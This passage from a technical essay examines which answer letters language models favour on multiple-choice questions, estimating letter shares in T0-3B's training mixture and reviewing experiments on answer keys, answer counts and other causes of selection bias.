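Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence against a letter preference, for the reason Ali's calculation shows. Ku also compared the letter shares with an even split and found no significant difference. But this test is unlikely to detect a preference in the strongest models, because a model that gets 98% of the answers right makes almost no guesses in which a preference could appear.

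In Ovcharov's hidden-question test, by contrast, models must choose mostly by guessing. Ovcharov ran the test, which covered 8,128 questions, in August and November 2026. The shares below are for some of the models tested.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 32% | 29% | 26% |
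| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5% | 21% | 31% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Ministral 8B | 2% | 25% | 45% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |

GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised about half the correct answers from their wording, which helps explain why their answers were spread evenly. This doesn't explain the result for gpt-oss-120b, which scored only 26.7% and still spread its answers almost perfectly evenly. Many models, including large ones, therefore have strong preferences when guessing, but not all do.

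Ovcharov hid the questions from the models and moved the correct answer through all four positions. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 52.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 18.0 for Amazon's Nova Pro and 8.5 for GPT-5.6. Because the models could not see the questions, these figures do not estimate the bias on an ordinary exam.

Some real tasks also lack a clearly correct answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to choose between policy responses and randomised their order. In one group of two-option questions, the GPT model chose the second option 61.8% of the time, Claude 54.7% and Gemini 49.9%. In another group, all three were within 0.3 percentage points of an even split, so the size of the preference varied with the scenarios even for the same model.

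### Which letters models favour

The bias varies in direction as well as size. Li and colleagues found that models were usually most accurate when the correct answer came first, while most of the models that Wei and colleagues tested favoured B or C. Some models in the teaching benchmark did worse when the correct answer was D, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3 chose D most often when guessing. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* reports that when writing questions, Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B.

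A preference for C, like the one Strobelt and colleagues reported for T0-3B, is therefore not unusual, but not all models have it. Even models from the same developer can favour different letters. In Ovcharov's test, Mistral's Pixtral Large favoured B, Ministral 8B favoured C, and Mistral Large 3 favoured D.

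## Counting answer letters in the training mixture

Because models favour different letters, T0-3B's preference for C needs an explanation specific to that model. Strobelt and colleagues pointed to the answer counts in its training mixture. BigScience published the mixture's datasets, templates and sampling rules, which is enough to estimate how often each letter was the target. The estimate supports part of their explanation, since D was rarer than A, B and C, but it does not explain why the model would prefer C to A or B.

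### A formula for letter shares

Let $w_d$ be dataset $d$'s share of all training examples whose target is a letter, and let $n_d$ be its answer count. Assume that its answer key is balanced, so that each letter is correct equally often. A four-option dataset then gives a quarter of its examples to each of A, B, C and D, and none to E. The share of the $k$-th letter in the whole mixture is

$$P_k = \sum_{d:\, n_d \ge k} \frac{w_d}{n_d}$$

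where the sum runs over the datasets with at least $k$ options.

The earlier invented mixture has equal numbers of three-, four- and five-option questions, so each $w_d$ is 1/3. D's share is then (1/4 + 1/5) / 3 = 15.0%. A, B and C have 26.1% each, and E has 6.7%. The formula also works for datasets of unequal size.

Moving one letter along the alphabet removes from the sum the datasets with exactly $k$ options and adds nothing:

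$$P_k - P_{k+1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d:\, n_d = k} w_d$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so the shares never rise from A onwards. In the example, the three-option dataset causes the whole 11.1-point drop from C to D.

Answer counts alone therefore cannot make C more common than A or B, or E more common than D, whatever the sizes of the datasets. Adding two-option questions would only make C rarer relative to A and B.

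Uneven answer keys remove this limit. If $q_{d,k}$ is the share of dataset $d$'s questions for which the $k$-th letter is correct, the general formula is

$$P_k = \sum_d w_d\, q_{d,k}$$

and one large dataset with many Cs in its key could put C first. But that would be a different explanation from the one Strobelt and colleagues gave, because it would work just as well if every dataset had four options.

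### Which templates ask for a letter

T0-3B's mixture contains 11 multiple-choice datasets, which do not include RACE. Webson and colleagues printed all 91 templates for these datasets in an appendix, and only 14 have a letter as the target.

| Dataset | Subject | Options | Templates | Letter as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Common sense | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Cosmos QA | Short passages | 4 | 13 | 4 |
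| QuAIL | Longer passages | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Social IQA | Social situations | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| WIQA | Effects of a change on a process | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| DREAM | Dialogues | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| QASC | Science | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| QuaRel | Everyday physics | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| QuaRTz | Cause and effect | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| SciQ | Science | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| WikiHop | Facts from several documents | Varies | 9 | 0 |

The other templates ask for the answer in words, for "yes" or "no", or for something else, such as an explanation or a new question. Five of CoS-E's 11 templates give the model the correct answer and ask why it is correct.

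The templates for QASC, the dataset Strobelt and colleagues cited for the upper end of their range, replace the answer letter with the option's words and list the options after dashes. T0-3B was therefore never trained to answer a QASC question with F, G or H, although the raw data labels the options A to H and the sample entry in the appendix has F as its correct answer. One QuaRel template also includes an instruction not to answer with A or B.

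WIQA differs from the other four datasets with letter targets because its letters have fixed meanings. A is always "more", B is always "less" and C is always "no effect". A model can learn these meanings once instead of matching a letter to a new option for each question.

SciQ's targets are words rather than letters, but a mistake in its templates may have trained T0-3B slightly to give answers that were not among the options. The templates shuffle the options by choosing at random from a list of 24 orders. In at least two templates, one of those orders repeats a wrong answer and leaves out the correct one, which is still the target. With 11,679 training questions, this would affect about 490 examples in each of those templates.

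### The letter shares in T0-3B's mixture

When the datasets are weighted, the cap on those with more than 500,000 examples doesn't affect the letter counts, because the largest dataset with letter targets, Social IQA, has 33,410 training questions.

The number of templates affects how often a dataset's questions appear in the mixture. A copy of the sampling code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, treats every template as a separate task. Below the cap, each task is weighted by the full size of its dataset, so a dataset with four letter templates contributes each of its questions four times. The code excludes some tasks, but none of the 14 with letter targets.

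The sizes below come from a copy of BigScience's dataset list, also on Hugging Face.

| Dataset | Questions | Letter templates | Letter examples | Share of letter examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | 25,262 | 4 | 101,048 | 41.3% |
| QuAIL | 10,246 | 5 | 51,230 | 20.9% |
| Social IQA | 33,410 | 1 | 33,410 | 13.7% |
| WIQA | 29,808 | 1 | 29,808 | 12.2% |
| CoS-E | 9,741 | 3 | 29,223 | 11.9% |
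| Total | | 14 | 244,719 | 100% |

Three-option questions supply 63,218 of the letter examples, four-option questions 152,278 and five-option questions 29,223. With balanced keys, the number of targets for each letter is:

- A, B and C: 63,218/3 + 152,278/4 + 29,223/5 = 64,987 each, or 26.6%
- D: 152,278/4 + 29,223/5 = 43,914, or 17.9%
- E: 29,223/5 = 5,845, or 2.4%

C is 1.48 times as common as D, compared with 1.74 times in the example with three equal datasets. If the answer keys are roughly balanced, early letters are therefore more common as targets in T0-3B's training mixture, as the second premise of the answer-count hypothesis states.

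The estimate assumes that the answer keys are balanced, that the templates in the appendix are the ones BigScience used in training, and that the sampling followed the code. Neither the T0 paper nor the dataset list confirms that the keys are balanced.

The third assumption is the easiest to vary. The paper describes the sampling as proportional to the number of examples in each dataset, which could mean that a dataset's templates share its weight. The next table compares the two readings. It also shows the result of ignoring the templates and counting each question once, by its number of answer options. That count leaves out WikiHop, whose number of options varies.

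| Method | A and B | C | D | E | F, G and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter targets, full weight per template | 26.6% each | 26.6% | 17.9% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Letter targets, weight shared among templates | 27.7% each | 27.7% | 14.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| All questions, whatever the target | 28.9% each | 27.2% | 10.6% | 2.1% | 0.7% each |

The two readings of the sampling rule give similar results. A count that ignores the templates makes D look much rarer than it was and includes three letters that were never answers. It is closer to a count of the correct answers' positions in the list, since a correct answer written in words also has a position.

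These shares make the 2022 pattern for C even weaker evidence. Chance alone would produce such a pattern about 15% of the time, and the figure would be only 15.6% if a letter's chance of coming second were proportional to its estimated training share. The figure could be higher, up to the 25% calculated earlier, because second place goes to the most frequent of several errors, which favours common letters.

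Letter targets were also a small part of T0-3B's training data. Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, has 363,846 examples and six templates, so it contributes about nine times as many examples as all the letter templates together. BigScience gives an average of 8.03 templates per dataset for T0. If every dataset below the cap had that many, the mixture would hold about 18 million examples, and about 1.3% of them would have a letter as the target. Nearly a quarter of a million letter examples could still teach a model a letter preference, but we can't tell from their small proportion how strong it would be.

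### How adding RACE would change the shares

T0+, a later variant with 11 billion parameters, has a larger mixture that includes both parts of RACE. The high-school part has 62,445 training questions and the middle-school part has 25,421, and each part has three templates with letter targets. The two parts add 263,598 letter examples, more than T0-3B's mixture has in total.

Because RACE questions always have four options, adding them makes D more common and E rarer:

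| Mixture | A, B and C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 and T0-3B | 26.6% each | 17.9% | 2.4% |
| The same with RACE | 25.7% each | 21.6% | 1.1% |

If letter frequencies in the training data affect the answers, T0+ should have a weaker preference for C over D than T0 does, and should give E less often. A four-option test that neither model was trained on would be a fairer comparison than RACE, because T0+ was trained on RACE questions.

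### What CoS-E's five options mean for E

E could be a target only because T0-3B's version of CoS-E had five options, not the three that Strobelt and colleagues gave. BigScience lists 9,741 training examples for the dataset, which confirms the version. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "cos_e"* gives 9,741 for the five-option version 1.11 and 7,610 for version 1.0.

The mistake may have come from the same card, which shows a placeholder entry with three choices, "a", "b" and "c", for both versions. Someone who looked up the answer count there could easily have taken the placeholder for a real question.

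If CoS-E had three options, as the 2022 paper describes, A, B and C would each have made up 28.1% of the letter targets and D 15.6%. T0-3B would have had no training examples with E as the target, since QASC doesn't supply any either. Correcting this error in the option count makes the paper's explanation more plausible for E, because the real mixture contains an estimated 5,845 such examples.

It remains a weak explanation, because all those examples listed a fifth option. T0-3B also saw 152,278 letter examples with four options, and E was not correct in any of them. If the model ignored the length of the list and learned only each letter's overall share of the answers, it would give E an average probability of about 2.4%, compared with 17.9% for D. That could often put E among the five most probable tokens, but would rarely make it the model's first choice.

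The type of question should also have helped. RACE, Cosmos QA and QuAIL all ask about a passage and have four options, while CoS-E asks short common-sense questions without a passage. Even a model that didn't count the options could have learned that E is never the answer to a question about a passage. T0-3B would have given E a noticeable probability on RACE only if it missed both clues, or if it carried over the tendency to answer E from CoS-E despite them.

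Strobelt and colleagues did not report any answers of F, G or H, which fits the absence of those letters from the targets. But a model that continued the series A, B, C, D by one letter would also produce E and not F, so the pattern doesn't favour the answer-count hypothesis over that alternative.

### How uneven the answer keys would have to be

Balanced answer keys would make A, B and C equally common as targets, so C could only have been the most common if a key was uneven. The letter templates wouldn't correct an uneven key, because they print the options in their stored order. For CoS-E, the loading script BigScience used keeps the option order of CommonsenseQA, the dataset that supplied the questions. Any surplus of one letter in CommonsenseQA's answer key would therefore carry over to the training targets.

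WIQA could produce a surplus of Cs because its option C always means "no effect". If "no effect" were the answer to half of its questions instead of a third, and the other two answers remained equally common, C would rise to 28.6% of all letter targets and A and B would fall to 25.5% each. C would then be the most common letter, but only 1.12 times as common as A.

Cosmos QA has more influence because it supplies 41.3% of the letter examples. Each percentage point above 25% in C's share of the Cosmos QA key adds about 0.4 points to C's overall share. Some Cosmos QA questions include "None of the above choices" as an option, and QuAIL has "not enough information". If such an option tended to appear in one position in either dataset, and it was correct unusually often or rarely, that dataset's key would be uneven.

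A large preference for C would require a very uneven answer key. For C to be 1.5 times as common as A and B, which is roughly its advantage over D, about 18,600 targets would have to move from A and B to C. If they all came from Cosmos QA, C would have to be the correct answer to about 43% of that dataset's questions. Someone could check this quickly by counting how often C is correct in Cosmos QA, and a share near 25% would rule out the dataset as the source of a large surplus.

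Training frequencies cannot plausibly explain why a model would choose E more often than D on four-option questions. Only CoS-E has E as an option, so even if E were correct for every CoS-E question, it would make up only 11.9% of the letter targets. D would still make up 15.6% from Cosmos QA and QuAIL if their keys were balanced. E could be more common than D only if D were also unusually rare in those two datasets.

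### Making an exact count

It isn't necessary to assume balanced keys, because BigScience released the finished training examples. BigScience's *Dataset Card for P3*, the card for its collection of prompted datasets, explains that some templates make random choices and that the release lets others use exactly the same examples. Each example includes the full prompt, the target text and, where the template defines them, the possible answers. An exact count of the letters would take four steps:

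1. List the tasks in the mixture named `t0_train`. The instructions on GitHub use `t0++_train` in their sample code, and copying that line would bring in RACE and other datasets that T0-3B never saw.
2. Remove spaces and line breaks from each target, then keep the targets that consist of one capital letter. The sample target on the card begins with a line break, so a search for exactly "A" could miss every A.
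3. Count the letters separately for each dataset and answer count. The list of possible answers usually shows how many options there were, but the WIQA letter template doesn't define one, so its answer count of three has to come from the template's text.
4. Weight each task by its sampling rate and add up the results.

The third step matters because a total for the whole mixture cannot show which datasets an imbalance comes from. Suppose 29% of the answers were C and 25% each were A and B. If the surplus of C came from WIQA, the model might have learned that changes often have no effect, which has no bearing on a RACE question. A surplus spread across Cosmos QA and QuAIL would be more relevant because those datasets, like RACE, ask about passages, and the text of option C differs from question to question.

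A count of single-letter targets also leaves out longer answers that contain the same tokens. In WIQA, two templates ask for the first step of a process, and their target for the sample entry is "A tree produces seeds." If the word "A" is the same token as the letter, training on this target also raises the probability of "A" at the start of a response. ROPES, a reading-comprehension dataset in the mixture, has a sample entry with the answer "cup B". The "B" follows another word, so it probably has little influence on how the model starts an answer.

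Counting first tokens across all the tasks is therefore useful too. Many English sentences start with the article "A", and very few start with "C" or "E" as a separate word. If T0-3B had learned one frequency for each first token, regardless of the prompt, these sentences would have made it favour A. A preference for C would then be even harder to explain by frequency alone.

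## Testing whether training data cause the bias

D was probably rarer than A, B and C among T0-3B's training targets. This could affect its answers on RACE only if the model learned how common each letter was overall and then failed to adjust to a list of four options. Training experiments can show whether that happened, unlike letter counts alone. They give good evidence that an uneven answer key shifts a model's guesses, but the evidence on answer counts is newer and less complete.

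### Uneven keys and uneven answer counts

Uneven answer keys and differences in the number of options can both make a letter common, but only an uneven key should lead a well-trained model to favour it. If C is correct for 40% of the four-option questions, the model should favour C when it has to guess on such a question. If C is correct more often than D only because some questions have just three options, the model should still guess evenly on four-option questions. The answer-count hypothesis therefore requires that the model fail to distinguish between three-option and four-option questions.

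The estimated letter shares for T0-3B's mixture show how much a model gains by keeping them apart. The table gives the average loss on questions whose content doesn't help the model, so it can only guess.

| How the model guesses | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 20% for each letter from A to E | 1.61 |
| The overall letter shares, whatever the list | 1.45 |
| Equal probability for each listed letter | 1.34 |

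The last figure weights the loss for three, four and five options by how common each answer count is:

$$0.258\ln 3 + 0.622\ln 4 + 0.119\ln 5 \approx 1.34$$

Learning the overall shares lowers the loss by 0.16, and adjusting to the list lowers it by another 0.12, so training favours the adjustment almost as strongly. But the gain applies only where the model has to guess, and only about 1.3% of T0-3B's training examples had letter targets. The model could conceivably have learned the overall shares without learning to adjust to the list.

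### Training on a skewed key

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) deliberately skewed an answer key. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four-option MMLU questions. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model a few solved examples, measured the probability it assigned to each correct answer, and labeled the questions it did badly on as unfamiliar. In one training set, the correct letters were evenly spread across all questions. In the other, they were evenly spread across the familiar questions, but the correct letter was B for half the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half.

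On familiar test questions, both fine-tuned models gave the correct letter a higher probability. As the questions became less familiar, the first model approached an even split between the four letters, and the second approached 50% B and 50% C. This supports two premises of the answer-count hypothesis: that models learn a general preference matching the letter frequencies in their training data, and that this preference matters most when they are unsure. The experiment doesn't test whether a model adjusts to the number of options, since that number never changed.

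The second model's guesses followed the distribution of correct answers among the unfamiliar questions, which was more skewed than the distribution across all questions. Another experiment, on short-answer trivia questions, supports the same conclusion. When Kang and colleagues used "I don't know" as the training target for unfamiliar questions, the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they used that target equally often but without regard to familiarity, how often the model gave the reply no longer depended on familiarity.

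For T0-3B, the letter shares among the questions it found hard may therefore matter more than the shares in the whole mixture. E makes up an estimated 2.4% of all letter targets, but it would make up 20% of those for hard questions if the model had trouble only with CoS-E. An exact count of the training data would be more informative if it also gave separate totals for the questions the base model gets wrong.

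Kang and colleagues also made E a common answer, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The model could answer A to D or choose E to abstain. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −3. A random guess among four letters is then worth

$$0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$$

points on average. When abstaining also cost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, it increasingly chose E. So a model can learn to fall back on E, but here the reward made E the best reply to a hard question. T0-3B had no such incentive on four-option questions, where E was never the target.

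Training can also make search models favour text in a particular position. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) describes training models to find passages whose relevant text was near the beginning, near the end or evenly spread across positions. For text near the beginning of a passage, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had a ranking score of 0.672 after training that emphasised beginnings and 0.415 after training that emphasised ends. For text far into a passage, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. After training on evenly spread text, scores varied less with position. These models don't answer multiple-choice questions, so this is only an analogy, but the design is good because it changes the position of the relevant text while keeping the same model.

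### Fine-tuning without a controlled key

Other studies of fine-tuning are harder to interpret. Wang's (2024) MIT master's thesis, *Investigating Fine-Tuning of Language Models for Multiple-Choice Questions*, used LoRA, which trains a small set of parameters instead of the whole model. Accuracy rose with balanced fine-tuning data and with more data, and it was highest when the training data resembled the test data. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the models chose letters more evenly, because a model that has learned that some letters are correct more often also gains accuracy on a test with the same skew.

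Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Exploiting Primacy Effect to Improve Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning strengthened models' preference for the first option. They say this is probably due to human-like patterns in the training data. By contrast, the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that on ARC questions, the instruction-tuned Salamandra language models had a weaker preference for early options than their base models. Xue, Hu and colleagues, in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, found that selection bias persisted after fine-tuning and attributed it mainly to weak symbol binding.

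Fine-tuning can apparently strengthen or weaken the bias, depending on the model and the data. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning cannot show which feature of the data was responsible, because the wording, subjects and answer key all change at once.

### Skewed keys in machine-written questions

Developers increasingly use language models to write multiple-choice questions, and the correct answers are often spread unevenly across the letters. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?*, Karch, Engel and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write four-option questions about doctoral theses, Wikipedia articles and machine-generated text. In all three sets, the correct answer was B or C around 80% of the time. Kang and colleagues shifted Llama 2's guesses with a similar distribution of answers, so training on such questions without shuffling the options could plausibly produce a preference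 for B and C.

Karch and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may write questions with a skewed answer key because it was trained on questions with a similar key, but they did not test this. They also found that models were less skewed when answering questions than when writing them, so the skew in a model's own questions is a poor guide to how biased it is when answering.

The skew is common, although its direction varies. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* reports that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured A or B, Gemini models favoured B and C, and almost all ten language models put the correct answer at D too rarely. Probes could partly predict the correct answer's position from a model's activations while it was still processing the question, before it had written any options. With the best settings, changing Llama-3.2-3B's activations near the end of the question moved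 the correct answer to B in over 22% of the questions where it would otherwise have been A. So at least part of the preference forms before the model writes the options.

Telling the models to balance the answer key helped, especially with models that reason before answering, but smaller models still produced uneven keys. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested fine-tuning models to produce outputs with intended probabilities. Most of them then spread the correct answers more evenly in medical questions, but one version of the training cut GPT-OSS-20B's share of usable questions from 100% to 21%. Shuffling the options after a model writes them is simpler and balances the key on average, regardless of which positions the model favors.

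Questions written by GPT-4o cannot explain T0-3B's behaviour, because GPT-4o came out years later. Machine-written questions matter for newer models, but there the cause would be an uneven answer key, not uneven answer counts.

### Position bias in reward models

Training can also favour a position even if no answer key favours one. Many language models are trained partly by reinforcement learning in which a second model, the reward model, scores their responses. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers in a certain position, the language model could learn to prefer that position too.

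*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions and moved the correct answer from A to D. All five had a position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28% across the positions. An older model based on DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, and each newer model favoured at least one position.

Fein and colleagues did not examine whether language models pick up these preferences during training. Any effect could be small, since answers to multiple-choice questions may be rare among the responses that a reward model scores. T0-3B cannot have picked up the preferences this way, because it was trained on fixed targets without a reward model.

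### Training on different answer counts

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of answer counts in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*. They started from 9,417 ten-option questions in MMLU-Pro, set 1,413 aside for testing, and made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the correct answer and drawing wrong ones at random. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on each version. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a program rewarded them whenever the answer matched the key. Another run mixed the five versions in equal parts.

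The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent, on tests with two, four and ten options.

| Trained on | Llama, 2 | Llama, 4 | Llama, 10 | Qwen, 2 | Qwen, 4 | Qwen, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 80.3 | 67.8 | 52.4 | 77.6 | 64.2 | 46.7 |
| 4 options | 80.0 | 70.0 | 56.2 | 72.2 | 65.2 | 48.6 |
| 10 options | 77.0 | 69.8 | 58.6 | 68.7 | 63.7 | 50.1 |
| Mixture of 2 to 10 | 80.0 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 71.3 | 64.6 | 49.0 |

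Models generally did best when the test questions had about as many options as the training questions. This was also true of the larger Qwen2.5-14B: training on two-option questions raised its accuracy from 81.9% to 86.1% on two-option questions, but only from 62.6% to 62.9% on ten-option questions.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often models chose each letter on ten-option questions, with each letter correct equally often. They sampled eight answers per question. After training on two-option questions, both models chose A and B far too often. After training on ten-option questions, they chose the letters nearly evenly. The original models were in between. Answer counts in training can therefore change which letters a model prefers.

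This supports the general idea behind the 2022 explanation, but T0-3B was trained on lists of several lengths. A model trained only on two-option questions gets no examples where C is correct, so it cannot learn how its answers should change with the length of the list. Two-option training also rewards guesses half the time. If it left the models guessing more often on ten-option questions, an existing preference for early letters would have become more visible. Guo and colleagues also do not say whether A and B were correct equally often in the training data.

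The mixed run is closer to T0-3B's case. If its answer key was balanced, A and B each made up 22.8% of the correct answers, and C and D 12.8% each. A model that ignored the number of options would favour A and B on four-option questions and sometimes answer E or a later letter. Accuracy on four-option questions was within 0.6 percentage points of the accuracy after training on four options alone. Accuracy may not reveal a letter preference, but frequent invalid answers should have lowered it. This is modest evidence that the models adjusted to the number of options. Guo and colleagues published neither letter shares nor a count of invalid answers for this run. Both models had already gone through instruction tuning, which may have taught them to follow the list of options.

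An earlier paper on finding causal links between events, *Enhancing Event Causality Identification with Rationale and Structure-Aware Causal Question Answering* (2024), also varied the number of options in training. It measured performance on that task, which doesn't show whether a model prefers certain letters.

### Letters that never appeared as targets

Another experiment kept the number of options fixed in training and varied it in the test. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, fine-tuned the base model Olmo 1B on 32,000 examples with four options each. Some runs used science questions from SciQ, some used SWAG, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, and some took half from each. They then tested the models on colour questions like the one about the lemon, with two, four or ten options.

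| Fine-tuned on | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 31% | 9% |
| SciQ | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| SWAG | 60% | 67% | 15% |
| Half of each | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The SciQ run's fine-tuning targets ran only from A to D, but the model could still use the letters from E to J almost perfectly. This is strong evidence against Bunn and colleagues' reading of the drop to 85% as a sign that the skill carries over poorly when the number of options changes. The SWAG run used the same number of options as the SciQ run and failed even on four-option questions, so the fine-tuning data mattered more than the number of options.

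Labels that are rare in training do not necessarily hurt other models either. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that when options were labeled with the names of Greek letters, two models that answer questions about images did about as well as with ordinary letters and better than with numbers.

So a model can follow the list in the prompt even when the list includes options that were not fine-tuning targets. But the colour questions are very easy, and letter frequencies should matter most on hard ones. Bunn and colleagues also used a ranking readout, which could not have recorded an invalid option.

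### An experiment on answer counts alone

A direct test would train copies of one base model on the same questions and change only the number of options. The ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro would suit this, because an experimenter can drop wrong options at random and then shuffle the rest. Three training sets would be enough:

| Training set | A, B and C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
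| Four options, balanced key | 25.0% each | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three to eight options, balanced key | 20.3% each | 14.7% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Four options, uneven key | 26.8% each | 19.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are each letter's share of the targets. The mixed set has the same number of questions for each answer count, and among questions with the same count, each letter is correct equally often. The uneven key has the same ratio of C to D as the mixed set, about 1.38. It serves as a check because a model that doesn't learn a letter bias from it hasn't had enough training to reveal an effect of answer counts.

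The best starting point is the version of T5 from which BigScience trained T0-3B. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) shows that the type of model can matter. When recalling lists, a T5 model was about equally likely to start from any item, while a recurrent network, which processes the list one item at a time, tended to start with the first. Repeating the experiment with a small model of the more common kind, which predicts each token from the preceding ones, would show whether the result extends beyond T5. The strongest current models are unsuitable because they rarely give invalid answers. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) reports two invalid responses from GPT-6 Astra on 6,200 five-option questions.

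All the models would then answer new four-option questions, with the correct answers spread evenly across A to D. Some questions should be unanswerable, such as strings of random words, so that any preference shows clearly. The experimenter would record the probability of each letter from A to H at the start of the answer, and also let the model write freely and count how often it chooses each letter that isn't an option. Shuffling the labels in part of the test would distinguish a preference for the letter D from a preference for the fourth position. Each model needs several training runs with different random seeds, since a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

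If the mixed model learned only the overall share of each letter, then on an unanswerable question with options A to D it would give D a probability of 14.7% and E to H a total of 24.4%. About a quarter of its guesses would be invalid if it sampled answers from these probabilities. Under greedy decoding none would be, because every listed letter is more probable than E. A model that adjusted fully to the number of options would give each listed letter 25%. The result may well lie between these two cases, so the experimenter should report probabilities as well as written answers.

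| Result on four-option questions | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Only the mixed and uneven-key models neglect D, and the mixed model also gives E to H more probability | Support for the hypothesis |
| The mixed model matches the balanced four-option model, while the uneven-key model neglects D | Evidence against the hypothesis, since models learn letter frequencies but adjust to the list |
| The mixed model gives E to H more probability but treats A to D evenly | Support for the part about invalid options only |
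| All three models favour C by the same amount | The preference comes from something other than these training sets |
| The uneven-key model shows no preference | Too little training to decide |

If only the mixed model favored C over A and B, this would not support the hypothesis, because the three letters are equally common in its training data.

This design favors the hypothesis more than T0-3B's training did. Because the same kinds of question appear with every answer count, the model can infer which letters are possible only from the length of the list, whereas T0-3B could also use the type of question. If the mixed model still adjusts fully, the 2022 explanation becomes hard to defend. If it doesn't, the next step is to give each subject its own answer count, as in T0-3B's mixture, and check whether the effect remains.

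## Other causes that could produce the same pattern

Answer counts in training can change which letters a model prefers, but something else may have made T0-3B favour C and give E as an answer. Researchers have proposed three other causes of selection bias: how often each letter appears in ordinary text, the model's trouble matching letters to options, and its uncertainty between the leading options. Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, causes a different bias.

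### Letter frequency in ordinary text

In ordinary English, "A" is a common word, while "B", "C" and "D" rarely stand alone. A model trained on a lot of English text may therefore give "A" a high probability at the start of an answer, whatever the question.

In Khatun and Brown's study, 13 of the 26 small models answered A to most or all questions, although A stood for "Yes", which was correct for only about 5% of the statements. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, 11 of the 13 still answered A. But A apparently stayed at the top of the list, so these models may have preferred the first position rather than the letter.

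Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separated letter bias from position bias in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, such as what sex a person is or whether they have health insurance. The prompt contained no information about the person, so the models could only guess. When A was always first, every model favoured A, and those with up to a few billion parameters did so most strongly. They then shuffled the letters and the options independently for five families of models. The preference for A was generally stronger than the preference for the first position, especially in small models.

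To test whether word frequency explained the preference for A, researchers replaced the label B with I, which starts English sentences even more often than A. Small models then favoured I over A. This is the best evidence for the frequency explanation, because I is rarely an option label, so a habit learned from lettered lists would not favour it.

Using labels of similar frequency, such as R, S, N and L, reduced letter bias only somewhat and made position bias more common. Letter bias still affected most questions, so word frequency is only part of its cause.

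The method may also exaggerate the effect, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a ranking readout, which can count an "I" or "A" that begins a sentence as a choice of that label.

A preference for a common letter can also exist inside a model without affecting its answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues found a fairly strong preference for A at layer 20 of a small Qwen model. They thought it might come from how often the letter appears in text, but from layer 22 onward the model treated the four letters much alike.

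Frequency is a less convincing explanation for some results from newer models. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the choices were Greek letters, Claude-4.6 chose γ 86% of the time and Grok 4 Fast chose it 72% of the time. The paper attributes this to the frequency of γ in scientific writing. But GPT 5.1 mostly chose β, and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose α 40% of the time. If these models were trained on much the same scientific literature, its letter frequencies cannot explain why their choices differ. Their training data may differ enough to explain it, but showing that would require counting the letters in each model's data.

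Text frequency predicts that T0-3B would prefer A, not C. It doesn't explain a preference for E either, because although E is the most common letter in English, it mostly appears inside words, where it is usually part of a longer token. Lettered lists on the web don't explain a preference for C, because a list that runs from A to C contains each of the three letters once.

### Trouble matching letters to options

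A model with weak symbol binding can favour the right option and still give the wrong letter. Robinson and colleagues measured symbol binding by asking the same question with the options in every possible order while keeping the letters fixed. Their measure, the proportion of plurality agreement (PPA), is the share of orders in which the model chose the option it picked most often overall.

Four options can appear in 24 orders. A model that chooses the same content in every order has a PPA of 100%, while a model that always answers A has a PPA of 25%, because each option appears under A in six of the orders.

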